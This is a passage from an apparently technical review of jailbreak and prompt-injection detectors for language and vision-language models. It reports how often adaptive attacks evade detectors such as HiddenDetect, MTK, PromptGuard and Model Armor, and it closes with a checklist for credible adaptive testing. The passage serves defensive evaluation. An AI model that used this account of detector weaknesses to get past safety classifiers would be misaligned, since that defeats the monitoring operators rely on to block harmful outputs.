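| Detector | TPR, ordinary attacks, Llama 2 | TPR, adaptive attacks, Llama 2 | Evasion success, Llama 2 | TPR, adaptive attacks, Vicuna | Evasion success, Vicuna |
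|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| MTK | 95% | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Adaptive attacks evaded the four earlier detectors an average of 60 percent of the time on Llama 2 and 88 percent on Vicuna. The detectors' results on ordinary attacks did not predict these failures. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.954 on ordinary attacks against Vicuna but caught none of the adaptive ones. The attacks also remained effective while evading these detectors, with attack success rates of 57 to 81 percent on Llama 2 and 81 to 92 percent on Vicuna.

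MTK held up much better, although the share of attacks it missed on Llama 2 rose from 5 to 24 percent.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 27 variants of the adaptive attack on MTK with Llama 2. The highest evasion success rate was 19 percent, slightly above the 17 percent in the main comparison. The variant that MTK caught least often, 29 percent of the time, had an ASR of only 21 percent. MTK caught at least 71 percent of the attacks from every variant with an ASR above 50 percent. Within this search, attackers had to accept a lower ASR to avoid detection by MTK more often, a tradeoff that had no comparable equivalent with the four earlier detectors.

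### How firm the MTK figures are

The evasion success rates in the table are not counts of attempts that both worked and escaped. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the ASR by the share of attacks missed, which assumes that the detector catches successful and failed attacks equally often. Without that assumption, the ASR and TPR only narrow the true rate to a range:

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR} - \text{TPR}) \;\le\; \text{evasion success} \;\le\; \min(\text{ASR},\ 1 - \text{TPR}).$$

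HiddenDetect had an ASR of 81 percent on Llama 2, and its possible rate ranges from 77 to 81 percent, so the assumption hardly matters. MTK's ASR on the same model was 72 percent, which gives a range of 0 to 24 percent. The lowest possible rate for any of the four earlier detectors on Llama 2 is 39 percent, for HSF, so MTK's lead in the main comparison doesn't depend on the assumption.

The assumption matters more for some of the 27 variants. In one, the ASR was 38 percent and MTK caught 52 percent of the attacks. Multiplying the ASR by the 48 percent that MTK missed gives an evasion success rate of 18 percent, but if all the successful attacks were among those missed, the true rate would be 38 percent. Counting the attempts that both succeeded and evaded MTK would give the true rate.

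These figures may also be based on few attacks. The test set for the main comparison had 500, but nearly all the TPRs for the 27 variants are multiples of 1/21 after rounding, such as 0.71, 0.76, 0.81 and 0.95. That would be very unlikely with 500 attacks per variant and suggests there were about 21. If so, MTK's TPR of 76 percent on Llama 2, which also appears in the main comparison, would mean it detected 16 of 21 attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 53 to 92 percent. At an ASR of 72 percent, the calculated evasion success rate would then be between about 6 and 34 percent.

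The threshold probably favours MTK too. It came from Dolly prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues found that correcting such a threshold for real traffic sharply lowers MTK's TPR on fixed attacks. Nobody has repeated the adaptive test with a corrected threshold, but the TPR would presumably fall in that test too.

The developers also tested their own detector, MTK, on two text-only models from 2023. They tried several attacks but could not target MTK's score directly, because the score depends on rankings. The result may therefore mean that inputs able to evade MTK are rare, or only that this search was poor at finding them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. The failures of the other four detectors are firmer evidence, because a single successful attack shows that a detector can be evaded.

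### What the multimodal papers tested

No comparable test exists for most VLM detectors. Zhang and colleagues used fixed attack sets when they tested MTK on VLMs, so MTK's adaptive results cover only text. Of four earlier multimodal detectors (JailGuard, HiddenDetect, LoD and JailDAM), they credit only JailGuard with handling adaptive attacks. Liang and colleagues tested LoD on attacks that other researchers had published for other purposes.

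Jing and colleagues leave testing SelfGuard against attacks that adapt both image and text to it for future work. They did test it on images with optimised noise, which it had not seen in training, and its AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.999 at four noise levels. HiddenDetect, on the smaller LLaVA-1.6, scored between 0.981 and 0.983. But the noise was aimed at the VLM, not at either detector, which makes this a zero-knowledge test in Carlini and Wagner's terms, so HiddenDetect's high score gives no more reason for confidence than its 0.954 on Vicuna.

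Kao and colleagues' stealthiness-aware images come closer to an adaptive test because the method that generates them takes into account the statistic their entropy-gap detector uses. These images reduced the detector's performance to near chance.

Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, tested their own defence against attackers who knew about its detector. The detector scores the risk of each input. The system answers low-risk inputs normally, refuses high-risk ones, and adds examples of safe behaviour to the prompt for those in between. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open VLM, the success rate of image attacks rose from 31.6 to 59.1 percent as the attacker's budget grew. With a hardened version of the detector, the rate reached 51.5 percent.

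These rates are for attacks on the whole system, so they count harmful answers that got through the defence. They can also depend heavily on the attacker's effort, and a paper that tested only the smallest budget could have reported a success rate about half as high for the same defence. Hardening the detector helped, but more than half of the attacks still worked.

Attackers can also target a service's availability by making its multimodal guard model flag harmless images. Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* that guard models are vulnerable to this.

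### Tests by outside researchers

The broadest independent test is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections in language models. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

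Four of the 12 were stand-alone detectors of prompt injection, which is a different problem from jailbreaking but calls for a similar kind of classifier. Attackers who could see each detector's score and verdict tried to get past it and make the model carry out an injected instruction. They succeeded at both more than 90 percent of the time against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard. Many of the successful inputs looked innocuous, and Nasr and colleagues concluded that the detectors couldn't flag them without a significantly higher FPR. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem either.

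Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take. An operator therefore can't infer from the results how many attackers would attempt such attacks. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers. None of the four detectors examined images, but there is little reason to expect images to help the defender, since Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detectors that all worked on images.

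People did better than automated attacks. On a selected subset of the defences and scenarios, the more than 500 participants in an online competition collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69 percent of the time. The comparison favours the people because it pools hundreds of them, but a real service also faces many attackers at once. Testing a detector only against automated attacks therefore leaves out the attacks most likely to break it.

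Some guard models fail on new prompts even when no attacker has adapted to them. Young (2025) tested ten text guards on 1,445 prompts in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3 percent, but its accuracy was 91.0 percent on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8 percent on new ones. These figures imply that about a tenth of the prompts, or roughly 145, were new, so the gap is far too large to be chance. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy was only 6.5 points lower on the new prompts.

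Young's new prompts did not target any particular guard, so the result belongs with the tests on unfamiliar attacks. A plausible explanation for the drop is that the guards had seen the public prompts, or similar ones, in training. The drop means that an attacker may need only a new prompt and no knowledge of the guard. The best overall score also went to a guard that was a poor choice against new prompts, because nine-tenths of that score came from public ones.

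### What a credible adaptive test reports

Anyone judging a claim that a detector resists adaptive attackers should look for five things in the report:

1. **What the attacker knew.** The report should specify whether the attacker had the detector's parameters, a description of its design, or only its verdicts. MELON, one of the prompt-injection defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, let through 76 percent of attacks by an attacker who didn't know how it worked and 95 percent by one who did. Operators should assume that the design will leak, but they can keep detection scores private, and a separate result for attackers who see only verdicts shows how much that helps.

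2. **How much effort the attacker could spend.** This includes the number of attempts per request, the computing power and any hours of human work. Success rates at several budgets are more useful than one, because they show whether the rate has levelled off. If it is still climbing at the largest budget, the reported figure is only a lower limit on what attackers can achieve.

3. **Harmful success and evasion on the same attempts.** The tester should count the attempts that did both. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* also recommends scoring each input by the best of several attacks. Suppose three attacks each succeed on 20 of 100 requests. If they succeed on different requests, an attacker who tries all three gets 60 harmful answers, but reporting the best single attack gives 20 percent. The 19 percent maximum for MTK is a figure of this second kind, so an attacker who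 could try all 27 variants on each request might do considerably better.

4. **The FPR, at a threshold set before the test.** A detector that flags everything withstands every attack. The benign inputs should resemble the operator's traffic, and any change made to resist the attacks, such as retraining, calls for a new measurement of the FPR as well as a new round of attacks.

5. **Who ran the test, and how they judged success.** Developers know their detector best, but they have little incentive to keep attacking it once it appears to hold. Outside testers should therefore get the code and a simple way to query the detector. Somebody should also read a sample of the successful answers, because an attack that is optimised against an automated judge can fool the judge without producing anything harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand for this reason.
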